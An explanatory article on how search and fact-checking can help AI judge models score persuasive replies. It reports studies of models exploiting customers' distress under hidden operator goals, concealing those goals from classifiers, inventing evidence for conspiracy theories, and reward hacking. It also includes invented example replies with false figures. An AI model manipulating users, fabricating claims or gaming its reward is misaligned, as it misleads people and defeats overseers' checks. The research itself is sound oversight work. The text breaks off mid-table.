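# Search and fact-checking tools for AI judges that rate persuasive responses

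## What an AI judge sees when it rates a persuasive reply

Companies that build AI language models use other AI models to help train and test them. A judge model is a language model that scores a response or picks the better of two, which only paid human raters used to do. Some responses are easy to judge because software can run a program or check a sum. A persuasive reply, meaning one that tries to change what a reader believes or does, is harder. Its quality depends partly on whether its facts are true, and an ordinary judge has only the text and what it learned in training, which may be outdated or wrong. A judge with search can look up evidence before it scores, though how much that helps depends on what the text left out.

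### How developers use judge models

To compare two models, a developer gives both the same prompts, has the judge pick the better answer each time, and counts the wins. To train a model, the developer uses the judge's choices to change how the model answers. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) describes a weakness that affects both uses. When a response contains many factual statements, an AI judge may give too much weight to the writing and too little to the facts. Human annotators do this too, and an assertive tone can sway their sense of what is true.

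*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a method from the AI company Anthropic that uses a judge's ratings for training. A model wrote two responses to a prompt designed to draw out harmful behaviour. A judge model then received a block of text containing the conversation, one written principle, and the two responses marked A and B, and output a probability for each letter. If A got 0.6 and B got 0.2, the label for that pair would record a 75% preference for A, since 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Bai and colleagues produced 182,831 such labels for harmlessness, added 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, and trained a reward model on the mixture.

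A reward model scores responses, and those scores are the training signal for another model, the policy model. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) scaled the scores in *WebGPT*, an OpenAI project, so that a rater has a 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) chance of preferring an answer that scores d points higher than another, or about 73% for a one-point gap. Reinforcement learning then shifts the policy model towards answers that score well, whatever the reason. When Bai and colleagues trained too long, some models began adding stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to their answers to hostile prompts. Raising the score in ways that do not serve its purpose is called reward hacking. A confident, invented statistic could raise the score in the same way if the judge cannot tell that it is made up.

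A developer can use written principles to tell the judge to watch for manipulation. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes the approach as feedback from AI models "conditioned only on a list of written principles". One principle in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2023) asks for the response that is least misleading or in bad faith, and least associated with manipulative activity. The judge works from one principle at a time, so that instruction applies to only some of the comparisons. When Anthropic (2023) asked about 1,000 Americans to help write rules for a chatbot, the resulting list of 75 principles included one asking for the response "as reliable, honest, and close to the truth as possible". Reading two responses is often enough for a judge to tell which is more hateful, but not which is closer to the truth, unless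 it already knows the answer.

Anthropic published a new constitution in January 2026, replacing its list of standalone principles with a long document. Its model Claude still does some of the judging, using the document to rank possible responses. Anthropic can use those rankings to train later versions of Claude.

### One reply, and what the text leaves out

In one invented case, a user writes, "My lease is up in March and I'm worried about the rent. Should I vote for the rent cap?" The assistant answers, "Vote no. After Harlow Bay capped rents, building permits fell 80% in a year. Every serious economist opposes caps. With your lease ending in March, you can't afford to get this wrong."

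The judge receives those sentences, a principle such as "choose the less manipulative response", and perhaps a rival answer. This input does not include evidence on whether permits fell, by how much, or whether the same thing happened in other cities. It does not show where the 80% came from, or whether the assistant had a source. It includes only what the reader said about her situation, so the judge cannot tell whether the cap would cover her building. It also does not reveal the speaker's aim. For example, a landlords' association might have set up the assistant and told it to argue for a no vote.

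A search can supply much of the evidence and can also find sources that support or contradict the figure, but it cannot show which of them, if any, the assistant used. Whether a reply is manipulative can also depend on the reader's circumstances and the speaker's aim, which are mostly not on the web.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested how much a conversation reveals about a model's hidden goal. They took 540 everyday decisions with two options each, recorded which option a model recommended by default, and then used its hidden system prompt to instruct it to steer the customer to the other option. In one case, an airline customer short of money asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without a goal, the model recommended the refund in all 20 samples. When told to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's tight finances as the reason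 to take it. A fact check finds nothing wrong with either dollar figure. Fourteen of the 15 models followed such goals, and 12 used a customer's distress or money trouble to do it.

Jiang and colleagues then asked judge models to distinguish replies that exploited the customer's disclosure from ordinary sales talk. Without special training, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.6-Flash were right about 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Both are their makers' smaller models, so a stronger judge may do better. A small classifier trained for the task was right 79% of the time when given only the reply, and 83% when also given the customer's message.

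A swap test shows the value of that message. It replaced the sentence in which a customer disclosed a vulnerability with its opposite ("Money is not an issue for me right now") and kept the reply the same. In 4,226 cases, this changed whether the reply counted as exploitative. On those cases, a classifier that read only the reply did no better than chance, while one that read both the message and the reply reached 96%. A developer who gives the judge only the reply therefore withholds evidence that the judge can't recover by searching.

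The aim behind a reply is harder still to detect. A classifier scored 95%, on a scale where 50% is guessing, at telling whether a push came from an operator's instruction when the instruction was open. When the operator told the assistant to hide its goal and write like a neutral adviser, the same method scored 61% on the open-source models and 53% on commercial models it had not trained on. Two human annotators did little better on a sample of 50 such replies, getting 56% and 66% right. Training on examples of hidden goals raised the 53% to 84%, so the concealment does leave traces, at least of kinds the classifier has trained on. Jiang and colleagues also suggest that platforms require operators to register their commercial goals, which a judge could then look up.

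To apply some definitions of manipulation, a judge needs even more than the operator's instructions. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark covering 15 manipulation strategies, includes one called "doubling down". It applies when a user points out an error or challenges the model's view, and the model both plans in its private reasoning not to give way and refuses in its reply to admit any limits to its position. A search could help establish whether the user was right about the error, but a judge with only the reply can't see the plan.

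### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Persuasion includes deception and manipulation, but much of it is harmless or useful. In its 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic counts evidence, demonstrations and well-reasoned arguments as legitimate means, along with accurate and relevant appeals to emotion or self-interest. Deception means trying to create false beliefs that a person has not agreed to and would not agree to if they understood what was happening. A speaker can deceive with true statements, through selective emphasis or misleading framing. Manipulation means trying to influence a person's beliefs or actions by illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency.

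*But what is your honest answer?* (Eshuijs, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2025) defines manipulation differently from Anthropic, as influence exerted for reasons beyond truth-telling, and includes deception, flattery and emotional pressure. A deliberate lie about building permits is manipulation under that definition, whereas under Anthropic's it is deception first, and a further argument is needed to show that it is also manipulation. A judge instructed to choose the less manipulative response can therefore rank the same responses differently depending on which definition it applies.

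In the rent-cap reply, a judge with a search tool can check the permit figure and can disprove the "every" claim by finding one serious economist who favours rent caps. A false claim isn't necessarily deceptive, because an assistant that repeats an honest mistake misinforms the reader without meaning to. The sentence about the lease is true, since the reader supplied the fact herself. The judge still has to decide whether it influences her through a relevant appeal to her interests or by frightening her into a quick decision, and no document can settle that.

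People find that judgement hard as well. Eshuijs and colleagues had three annotators per question rank three responses by how manipulative they were. Agreement on single items was only 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But in the nine of 13 categories that the researchers kept, annotators rated the response written under manipulative instructions as worse than the plain one 92% of the time. So a developer can put some trust in an average over many replies, but much less in the score for any single reply.

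The same experiments showed that a judge who sees only one reply also lacks a reference point for how honest that reply could have been. Eshuijs and colleagues produced one by adjusting the assessed model's internal activations so that it wrote a more honest version of its answer. When a GPT-4.1 judge also saw that version, its score for ranking manipulative replies above plain ones rose from 0.893 to 0.946, where 0.5 is guessing. The gains were especially large for replies that implied expertise through jargon and uncited studies. A search might also help with those replies, since it can show whether the studies exist.

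### From quoted evidence to judges that search

Developers gave evidence to human raters before they gave search tools to AI judges. Nakano and colleagues had a version of GPT-3 browse the web and save quoted passages, then showed raters the quotes with each answer so that they could assess how well the sources supported a claim without doing their own research. They warned that this encourages a model to cherry-pick references that raters will find convincing. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, a 2022 DeepMind project, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues asked raters whether an answer was plausible and, separately, whether a verbatim quote was enough to show that all of it was true. Their reward model learned to predict both labels and the raters' overall preference. They did not filter out untrustworthy sources, and they concluded that a claim can have supporting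 evidence and still be false. In both projects, the model under assessment gathered its own evidence. By 2025, researchers had made search part of the judging. Findeis and colleagues ran a web-based fact check on the responses and gave the results to the model that chose between them, while Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *OPENREWARD*, trained a reward model to call search tools itself.

### Four places to attach a fact check

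A developer can attach a check before, during, alongside or after the scoring.

| Place | When it runs | Who picks the claims | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report to the judge | Before scoring | A separate checker | What the judge reads |
| Tool the judge calls | During scoring | The judge | What the judge reads, one search at a time |
| Separate reward term | Alongside scoring | A separate checker | The total reward, whatever the judge prefers |
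| Audit | After scoring | Whoever runs the audit | Later decisions about the judge |

Findeis and colleagues built a system that gives its judge a report, although they call the system's parts tools. A model first answers questions about each response to decide whether a fact check would be useful. If so, a checker splits the response into single facts and looks each one up. A model then reads both responses with all the results and chooses between them. It can weigh a small error against a good argument, but it can also ignore the report. If no check seems useful, the system uses an ordinary judge instead.

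Hu and colleagues let the judge choose its own tools. Their model picks a tool, reads the result and picks the next, then names the better response with a brief explanation after a limited number of calls. This requires what they call a generative reward model, which writes its judgement in words. The other common type, a scalar reward model, outputs only a number, so it cannot compose a search query. A judge that chooses its own searches can look further into what it finds, such as a retraction in the first set of results. It can also stop too early, or search only for the claims it already rates as doubtful. Both groups report more accurate choices with tools, though Findeis and colleagues did not find this in every case.

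In a pipeline like that of Bai and colleagues, a report or a tool affects the policy model only indirectly. The judge labels pairs of responses, and the reward model learns from those labels and then scores new responses from their text alone. It may learn what well-supported replies tend to look like without being able to check a new one.

A separate reward term avoids this by scoring the facts of each new response directly. In its simplest form, the total reward is R = J + λF, where J is the judge's score, F is factual precision (the share of a reply's checked claims that the evidence supports) and λ sets the weight given to F. If the evidence supports the permit figure in the rent-cap reply but not the claim about economists, F is 1/2, however highly the judge rates the prose. The remark about the lease is not counted in F, so only J can reflect any pressure it puts on the reader.

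In an audit, the developer samples pairs that the judge has already scored, checks their claims, and counts how often the judge preferred the reply with more false claims. The result can justify a new principle, a different judge, or moving the check to one of the earlier places. The audit doesn't change the scores, so it comes too late for any policy model that has already trained on them.

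## Why accuracy has to be checked separately from persuasiveness

A fact check takes time and money, and a developer could skip it if the more persuasive of two replies were usually also the more accurate. That might be the case, because a writer defending a true claim has more good evidence to draw on, and readers may notice when an argument has little support. But people rarely look things up in the middle of a conversation, so an invented figure may persuade them as well as a real one. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether more persuasive replies are also more accurate by having AI models argue with thousands of people and then checking the models' claims.

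### More claims, more persuasion

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest of these tests. In three experiments, UK adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. Each participant rated some statements about an issue from 0 to 100, chatted with the model for two to ten turns, and then rated the statements again. The model had instructions to argue for one position from a politically balanced set of 707. The persuasive effect is how many points closer to the model's side these participants' final ratings were than those of a control group that had no such conversation. The total of 76,977 participants counts some of the 42,357 individuals more than once.

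The researchers gave each model one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt told it only to be as persuasive as possible. Others told it to tell stories, to appeal to the participant's moral values, or to draw out the participant's views before arguing. The information prompt, which asked for plenty of facts and evidence, was the most effective. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. The prompts about moral values and drawing out views first were less persuasive than the basic one, and tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point.

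The number of factual claims seems to explain much of this. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the fact-checkable claims from every conversation, then compared the prompts by claim density, the number of such claims per conversation. Each extra claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and claim density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all the conditions they tested. Because the prompts were assigned at random, the result can't simply reflect keen participants drawing out more claims. But a prompt changes more than the number of claims, so some of the effect may come from other differences, such as tone.

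In later experiments reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea by slowing the AI down. They first compared the persuasiveness of models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and ChatGPT-4o with that of people. The AI moved opinion by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid research. In a separate experiment, it moved opinion by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers. When the aim was to raise money for Save the Children, participants gave about 15p more of a £1 bonus after talking to the AI than after talking to a canvasser.

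The researchers then coached the debaters, letting them practise against the AI that had beaten them, and also tested an AI limited to the debaters' pace. Without the limit, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds. The limit cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each fell by about 12 points, and their sense of being understood fell by about 7. The limit changed the length, speed and number of claims together, but in a statistical model that included both claims and words, the number of claims was more strongly linked to persuasion.

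Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. If participants had accepted the true claims and discounted the false ones, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor. Thirteen averages are too few to put much weight on the exact gap, but Hackenburg and colleagues also found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion.

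### Where persuasion rose, accuracy fell

An AI that persuades by making more claims could still be accurate. To check, Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search score the accuracy of the 466,769 claims from the 2025 experiments on a scale from 0 to 100, and counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate. On a sample of messages, the model's scores tracked those of two professional fact-checkers fairly closely. By this standard, 81% of the claims were accurate, a fairly good rate for models instructed to persuade.

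The most persuasive models were less accurate when they used the information prompt, which was the most persuasive prompt. With it, 62% of the claims from GPT-4o's March 2025 version were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Since the same model's accuracy differs by more than 10 points between experiments, the drops within each experiment are better evidence than the percentages themselves.

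The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. The two versions are about the same size, so the difference probably comes from how OpenAI trained them after pretraining. Selecting an open model's replies for predicted persuasiveness also made them more persuasive and less accurate, though by smaller amounts.

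Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated how far someone could move opinion by combining the most persuasive choices of model, prompt, training and personalisation. They used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive. These moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30.0% were inaccurate (29.7% in the July 2025 preprint), or about seven inaccurate claims per conversation. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% were inaccurate, or about one.

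The experiments don't show that lying makes a model more persuasive. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points and its persuasive effect fell by 0.7 points, a drop small enough to be chance. This is a weak test, because the instruction barely changed how much the model made up. But across all conditions, after adjusting for the total number of claims, the researchers also found no sign that inaccurate claims added persuasion.

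Inaccuracy therefore looks more like a by-product of making many claims than a cause of persuasion. A model told to supply more and more facts may run out of reliable ones and fill in with guesses, though the experiments didn't test that explanation.

### Why readers' reactions are not enough

All this matters more because participants in the 2026 experiments seemed largely not to notice false claims or hold them against the speaker. Their ratings of whether their partner had "lied or made things up" had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot.

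In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test, in which one side was usually wrong. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued either for or against it. A web-based check rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o that lacked its usual safeguards and was allowed to invent evidence. On a scale of 0 to 100, belief rose by 13.6 points among people who heard the case for their theory and fell by 12.1 points among those who heard the case against it. More than a quarter of the claims for the theories were false, compared with 12% of those against. Participants still rated the arguments for the theories as stronger (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84) and more informative, and trust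 in AI rose more among those who heard them.

Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments and kept only the conversations in which the model followed its instructions. In these conversations, participants rated the model higher when it argued against the theory than when it argued for it, but the researchers found no clear sign that this lead depended on how many of the claims were false.

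A score based on readers' reactions will therefore not penalise falsehood. Suppose a policy model writes two replies about the rent cap. The first makes four true claims, and the second makes the same four plus three invented ones. At 0.3 points per claim, the second should move readers about 0.9 points further, and they are hardly more likely to feel lied to. A reward model trained to predict readers' reactions will score the second reply higher. A false claim raises the score no more than a true one does, but inventing a claim is easier than finding a true one, so the policy model will learn to pad its answers with invented claims.

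A separate term for accuracy can reverse the choice. In the formula R = J + λF, F is factual precision, which is 1 for the first reply and 4/7 for the second. If J counts points of opinion change, the second reply leads by 0.9 on J but trails by 3/7 on F, so the first reply wins whenever λ is above 0.9 / (3/7) = 2.1. The 0.3 figure comes from averages over whole conversations, so this calculation shows the direction of the pressure better than its size.

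These experiments tested human readers, and an AI judge may do better. A strong model will sometimes detect a wrong figure that a reader misses. But developers often train reward models on human choices, which would teach the models to miss the same errors.

People respond to accuracy once someone points out the errors. After the conversations that promoted a theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that the AI might have misled them, and had a second model rebut each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. The warning may have caused some of the drop, but the result suggests that participants cared about the truth and had lacked information. A judge with a search tool can get that information before it scores the reply.

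People's willingness to share a claim may also be a better guide to its accuracy than their belief in it. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues had participants write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and say how likely they would be to share it. After hearing the case against the theory, the proportion who would share a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points. After hearing the case for it, the proportion rose by less than 9 points with three of the four models and fell with the other. So people seem more careful about what they would say in public than about what they privately believe. A developer could ask raters what they would share, but their answers would be about the overall conclusion and would not show which of a reply's claims were false.

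### Evidence that chatbots inform people

Other research is more reassuring about what people learn from AI. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 UK adults conducted just after the 2024 general election. It estimates that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot to look up political information relevant to their vote.

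In a trial with 1,147 people, participants rated their belief in true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of the four topics, using either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the statements again. On the topics they researched, belief in the true statements rose and belief in the false ones fell. The two methods worked about equally well. The estimated effect of the research was 0.26, and the estimated difference between chatbot and search engine was 0.02 (plausible range −0.09 to 0.13). People using chatbots finished 6% to 10% faster.

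Another trial, with 1,711 people, tested GPT-4o with instructions either to promote a randomly chosen view or to agree with the participant's existing view. Neither version left people less well informed than ordinary GPT-4o did. This result seems to conflict with the 2025 persuasion experiments, in which a prompt that made GPT-4o more persuasive also made it less accurate.

The task may explain part of the difference. In Luettgau and colleagues' trials, participants researched a topic and could steer the conversation towards what they wanted to know, while in the persuasion experiments the model was arguing for a position. The trials also measured belief in a fixed list of statements, so an invented statistic about something not on the list would not affect the result.

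A reader can also learn more and be misled more in the same conversation. With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate, so at least 15 were accurate and 9 inaccurate. With other prompts it made fewer than 10 claims, of which 78% were accurate, so at most about 8 were accurate and 2 inaccurate. A test of general knowledge could show a gain from a conversation with the information prompt, even though that conversation contained several times as many false claims as one with another prompt.

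The trials were short, covered four issues in one country, and used chatbots that mostly predate built-in web search. The UK government's AI Security Institute, whose researchers led the work, notes in *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* that the pattern could change as companies release new models. Still, the results are good evidence against the idea that chatbots generally make people believe false things about politics. They are less useful to a developer choosing between two replies, because an average gain in knowledge doesn't show which reply contains an invented figure.

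In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, though others were far less accurate. The AI's effect on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later. This fading limits the harm from any one conversation, but it doesn't make readers' immediate reactions a better guide to accuracy.

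### What an accuracy instruction changes

An easier alternative to checking every reply is to tell the model to be accurate. Costello and colleagues tried this in their third experiment. In the first two, the prompt had allowed the model to invent evidence. In the third, they removed that permission and told the model that it "MUST always use accurate and truthful arguments" while still trying to persuade. They then had a search-enabled model from Perplexity score the claims for accuracy from 0 to 100, and counted those below 40 as false.

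| Version of GPT-4o | False claims when arguing for the theory | Rise in belief after the case for it | Fall in belief after the case against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, free to invent | 26.5% | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard, free to invent | 22.8% | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Standard, told to be accurate | 5.9% | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |

The instruction made the model much worse at promoting conspiracy theories and left it about as good at arguing against them. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model failed to argue for the theory as told, often because it began setting out accurate facts and ended up arguing the other side. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Where the model did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the standard version's effect. Most of its claims had been accurate even before the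 instruction, and a model can mislead people with true statements.

The comparison is between a model allowed to lie and one told to be truthful, so telling an ordinary assistant, which has neither instruction, to be truthful might make less difference. Costello and colleagues also recruited participants separately for each experiment, and those in the third were about 11 years younger on average than those in the second. That is unlikely to explain the result, since the arguments against the theories worked about equally well in both groups and age did not predict how much people changed their minds.

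An instruction like this takes almost no effort to add, so a developer has little reason not to use one. But it works only if the model can distinguish true claims from false ones and follows the instruction, so a developer still has to check some claims to find out whether it works. Models differed widely in the fourth experiment, in which Costello and colleagues gave four newer models the original prompt, which allowed them to invent evidence. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories anyway, and only 3.6% of its claims in favour of them were false. The other three usually argued for them as instructed, and the share of their claims in favour that were false was 40.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 82.1% for xAI's Grok 4 and 88.6% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

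Of those three models, Claude made the fewest false claims and was also the most persuasive. It raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points, compared with 20.9 for Grok and 16.1 for Gemini. The models differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that accuracy helped Claude. But a developer who saw only these persuasion results couldn't have known that Gemini's claims were false more than twice as often as Claude's.

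## Checking the claims in one reply, step by step

An error rate like Gemini's 88.6% depends on how the checker divides a reply into claims and what it accepts as evidence. Most automatic checkers split the reply into single claims, rewrite each one to make sense on its own, drop any that evidence can't settle, search the web, compare the results with each claim, and combine the verdicts into a score. The developer makes choices at every step, and together these can change the same reply's score by 20 points or more.

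The best-known version is SAFE, short for search-augmented factuality evaluator, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024. It builds on FActScore, a 2023 method that splits a biography into short facts and compares each one with a Wikipedia page. According to Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, SAFE works like this:

1. Split the reply into short facts.
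2. Rewrite each fact so that it is self-contained.
3. Discard facts that are irrelevant to the question.
4. Write a Google query for each remaining fact and collect the results, five times by default.
5. Decide whether the results support the fact.

In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) changed most of these steps. Their method, VeriScore, is still in use, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) used it as the main measure of accuracy, with GPT-5 doing the checking.

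### A reply about speed limits

Suppose a user asks whether their city should lower its default speed limit to 20mph. The assistant argues for the change by pointing to Wales, which made 20mph the default on most residential and busy pedestrian streets in 2023. The reply is invented, but all but one of its statistics come from official data.

> Yes, your city should make 20mph the default, and Wales shows why. After Wales lowered its default limit from 30mph in September 2023, average speeds on the main roads it monitored fell by 8mph. In 2025, police there recorded 1,469 collisions on 20mph and 30mph roads, 22% fewer than in 2022. The lower limit caused that fall. In Scotland, which has no such default, collisions on 20mph and 30mph roads rose by 1.5% between mid-2023 and the end of 2024. If your city follows Wales, it will probably see a similar drop within two years. Getting children to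 school safely matters more than saving drivers a minute. How many more families have to get that phone call before the council acts?

The collision figures are correct and the speed figure is wrong. People dispute the claim about what caused the fall. The comparison with Scotland is accurate but selective, because it leaves out England. The reply ends with a prediction, a value judgement and a rhetorical question.

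### Splitting the reply

The sentence about collisions in 2025 makes two claims, one about the total and one about the percentage change since 2022. A checker that keeps them together has to give both the same verdict, so a wrong percentage would also count against a correct total. But splitting too finely produces claims such as "police in Wales record collisions", which are true but useless to the judge.

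Song and colleagues found that SAFE often splits text into too many claims. From a sentence about Longwood House, it extracted four overlapping claims, from "Longwood House is a place" to the claim that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world. It also extracted "3.2 is a number." When every claim counts equally, trivial true claims like these raise the score and hide errors elsewhere.

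Splitting a sentence into separate facts can lose the claim that one thing caused another. One of Song and colleagues' examples is the claim that winning a karate championship "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as a great martial artist. A checker can confirm that he won and that he had the reputation without learning whether the win contributed to it. Similarly, for "The lower limit caused that fall," a checker can confirm that Wales lowered the limit and that collisions fell, but those two facts don't show that one caused the other. The checker therefore has to keep the sentence whole.

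VeriScore is designed to avoid both mistakes by extracting claims that each describe a single event or state, with any details needed to identify it, such as the time and place. The speed claim needs such a detail because Transport for Wales, the public body that monitors the policy, measured speeds at 43 places on main through roads. Even with the right number, "average speeds in Wales fell" would claim more than this evidence supports, so the claim needs to keep "on the main roads it monitored".

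Song and colleagues compared the two methods by showing three annotators the claims that each had extracted from 120 texts and asking which list had more checkable content and less of everything else. The annotators preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgements. The test was a little unfair to SAFE because it left out its step for discarding irrelevant facts. But Song and colleagues also found that this step discards claims worth checking, so including it might not have helped much.

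### Making each claim stand alone

The checker has to rewrite a claim like "The lower limit caused that fall" before searching, because it doesn't specify which limit or which fall. The rewritten claim should be something like "The default 20mph limit caused the 22% fall in collisions on 20mph and 30mph roads in Wales between 2022 and 2025." FActScore skipped this step, so it produced facts such as "The film was directed by Taylor Hackford" that didn't identify the film.

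SAFE extracts claims and then rewrites them. VeriScore does both at once, which is quicker. It goes through the reply one sentence at a time and gives the model that sentence, up to three sentences before it and one after, along with the question if the reply answers one. This is enough context for the speed-limit reply, where "a similar drop" refers to a figure three sentences earlier, but it might not be for a longer argument that ends by returning to a figure from its opening.

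A rewrite can also change what the claim means. If the model took "that fall" to be the fall in speeds, the checker would look for evidence that a lower limit slows traffic. Such evidence is much easier to find than evidence that the limit caused a 22% fall in collisions. The checker would then mark the claim as supported, and the only sign of the error would be in the rewritten text. Keeping the original sentence next to each rewritten claim would help developers catch such errors.

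### Dropping what evidence cannot settle

SAFE discards facts irrelevant to the question but doesn't test whether a statement can be checked. Song and colleagues found "I am 1000% better" among the claims it extracted. VeriScore's instructions exclude advice, fiction and subjective opinions. *VeriFastScore* (2025), a faster version, adds that claims should be verifiable with reliable outside sources.

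This filter adapts well to different kinds of text. Song and colleagues ran VeriScore on GPT-4's writing and extracted 0.03 claims per sentence from short stories, 0.92 from answers to ordinary chatbot users, and 2.31 from continuations of non-fiction books.

In the speed-limit reply, the checker should drop the advice in the first line and the judgement about children and drivers. If it kept them, it would find no evidence for either and mark the reply down for having an opinion.

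The prediction is harder to check because no source can confirm something that hasn't happened, but results from earlier 20mph limits are relevant. *What impact has 20mph had on road safety in Wales?* (2026), by the Welsh parliament's research service, Senedd Research, interprets the national figures, and another Senedd Research article describes evidence from elsewhere. Belfast introduced 20mph limits on 76 city-centre streets in 2016, and a later review found little effect on collisions, casualties or speeds. A 2018 review for the Welsh Government found "moderate to strong" evidence that such limits reduce casualties.

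It seems better to drop the prediction from the score and tell the judge that the reply contains one. A checker could instead use this evidence by replacing the prediction with a claim about the past, such as "cities that adopt 20mph limits usually have about a fifth fewer collisions two years later", but the assistant didn't say that, so the verdict would be on the checker's own wording.

### Searching for evidence

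VeriScore saves a step by using the claim itself as the search query. It collects up to ten results, each with a title, a link and a short extract. This works well for simple facts, but it favours pages that share the claim's wording. For the causal claim, a likely match is the Welsh Government's October 2026 press release *Road collisions and casualties continue to fall*, whose full title adds that the "20mph limit makes real impact".

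*FactSearch* (Fang and Mackenzie, 2026) tries to reduce this bias by having a model write two queries for each claim and sending them to five search engines. One query might be "did the limit reduce collisions in Wales" and the other "why have collisions in Wales been falling". The second is more likely to find other explanations. For the speed claim, a query should probably leave out the number, since a search for "8mph" will favour pages that contain that figure.

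A query can also be too broad. A search for road deaths in Wales would find that 91 people died in 2025, seven more than in 2024. Price (2026) reports in *Reform UK accused of twisting 20mph road death figures* that opponents of the policy used figures for all roads to argue that it had failed, although the increase in deaths was on 60mph and 70mph roads. A checker that relied on the figures for all roads might mark the reply's correct claim about 20mph and 30mph roads as false.

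Searching several times lets the checker follow up on what it finds. For example, after finding Transport for Wales's July 2025 report, it could look for newer data. It would then find *Declining compliance with 20mph limits in Wales* (Clark, 2026), which reports that drivers' compliance with the limit had worsened again by February 2026. That makes an 8mph fall even less likely.

More searching doesn't always help. Zhao and colleagues found that SAFE's five searches per fact returned many duplicates, and that extra results could distract the model. In Song and colleagues' tests, the first result helped settle a claim 36% of the time and the last 13%.

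### Reading the results and giving a verdict

Under VeriScore's original rules, a claim is supported only if the search results support every part of it. It is contradicted if they contradict any part. It is inconclusive if they neither support nor contradict some part, or if they both support and contradict the same part.

The speed claim is easy to judge from Transport for Wales' *Default 20mph speed limit on restricted roads* (2025), which gives an average of 28.7mph before the change and 24.9mph in winter 2024/25, a fall of 3.8mph. The collision claims require a calculation from the Welsh Government's statistics for 2025, which show 1,469 collisions on 20mph and 30mph roads, compared with 1,886 in 2022, a fall of 22% ((1,886 − 1,469) / 1,886).

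Checking the causal claim takes more than matching words. According to Nation.Cymru's *Casualties on Wales’ 20mph and 30mph roads fall by 35%* (2026), the Welsh transport minister described the latest figures as more evidence that the limit is making roads safer. In Price's article, an opposition politician argues that the limit has made roads more dangerous. A checker that looks only for a source that agrees with the claim could therefore reach either verdict.

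Comparing Wales with its neighbours gives better evidence. Senedd Research found that between mid-2023 and the end of 2024, collisions on 20mph and 30mph roads fell by 22.5% in Wales and 4.7% in England, but rose by 1.5% in Scotland. It concluded that the policy seems to have reduced collisions and casualties, but that it is still early to judge.

However, collisions on these roads had been falling for a decade, so some of the drop might have happened anyway. There are no official figures for how much traffic uses roads with each speed limit, so nobody can rule out that drivers switched to other routes. The Welsh Government's *Chief statistician's update* (2024) recommends comparing at least three years of data from before and after the change, because short-term figures are volatile. The Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR) advises people to be sceptical of very confident claims about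 what the limit caused.

The limit probably helped, but the reply attributes the whole fall to it. The best verdict on that claim is "not settled". The weaker claim that "the lower limit helped reduce collisions" would have a good chance of being supported. The verdict may change, because although three years had passed by September 2026, the figures published in October ran only to June, and the final official evaluation is due in 2029.

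The table shows the result for all seven claims.

| Claim | Query | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
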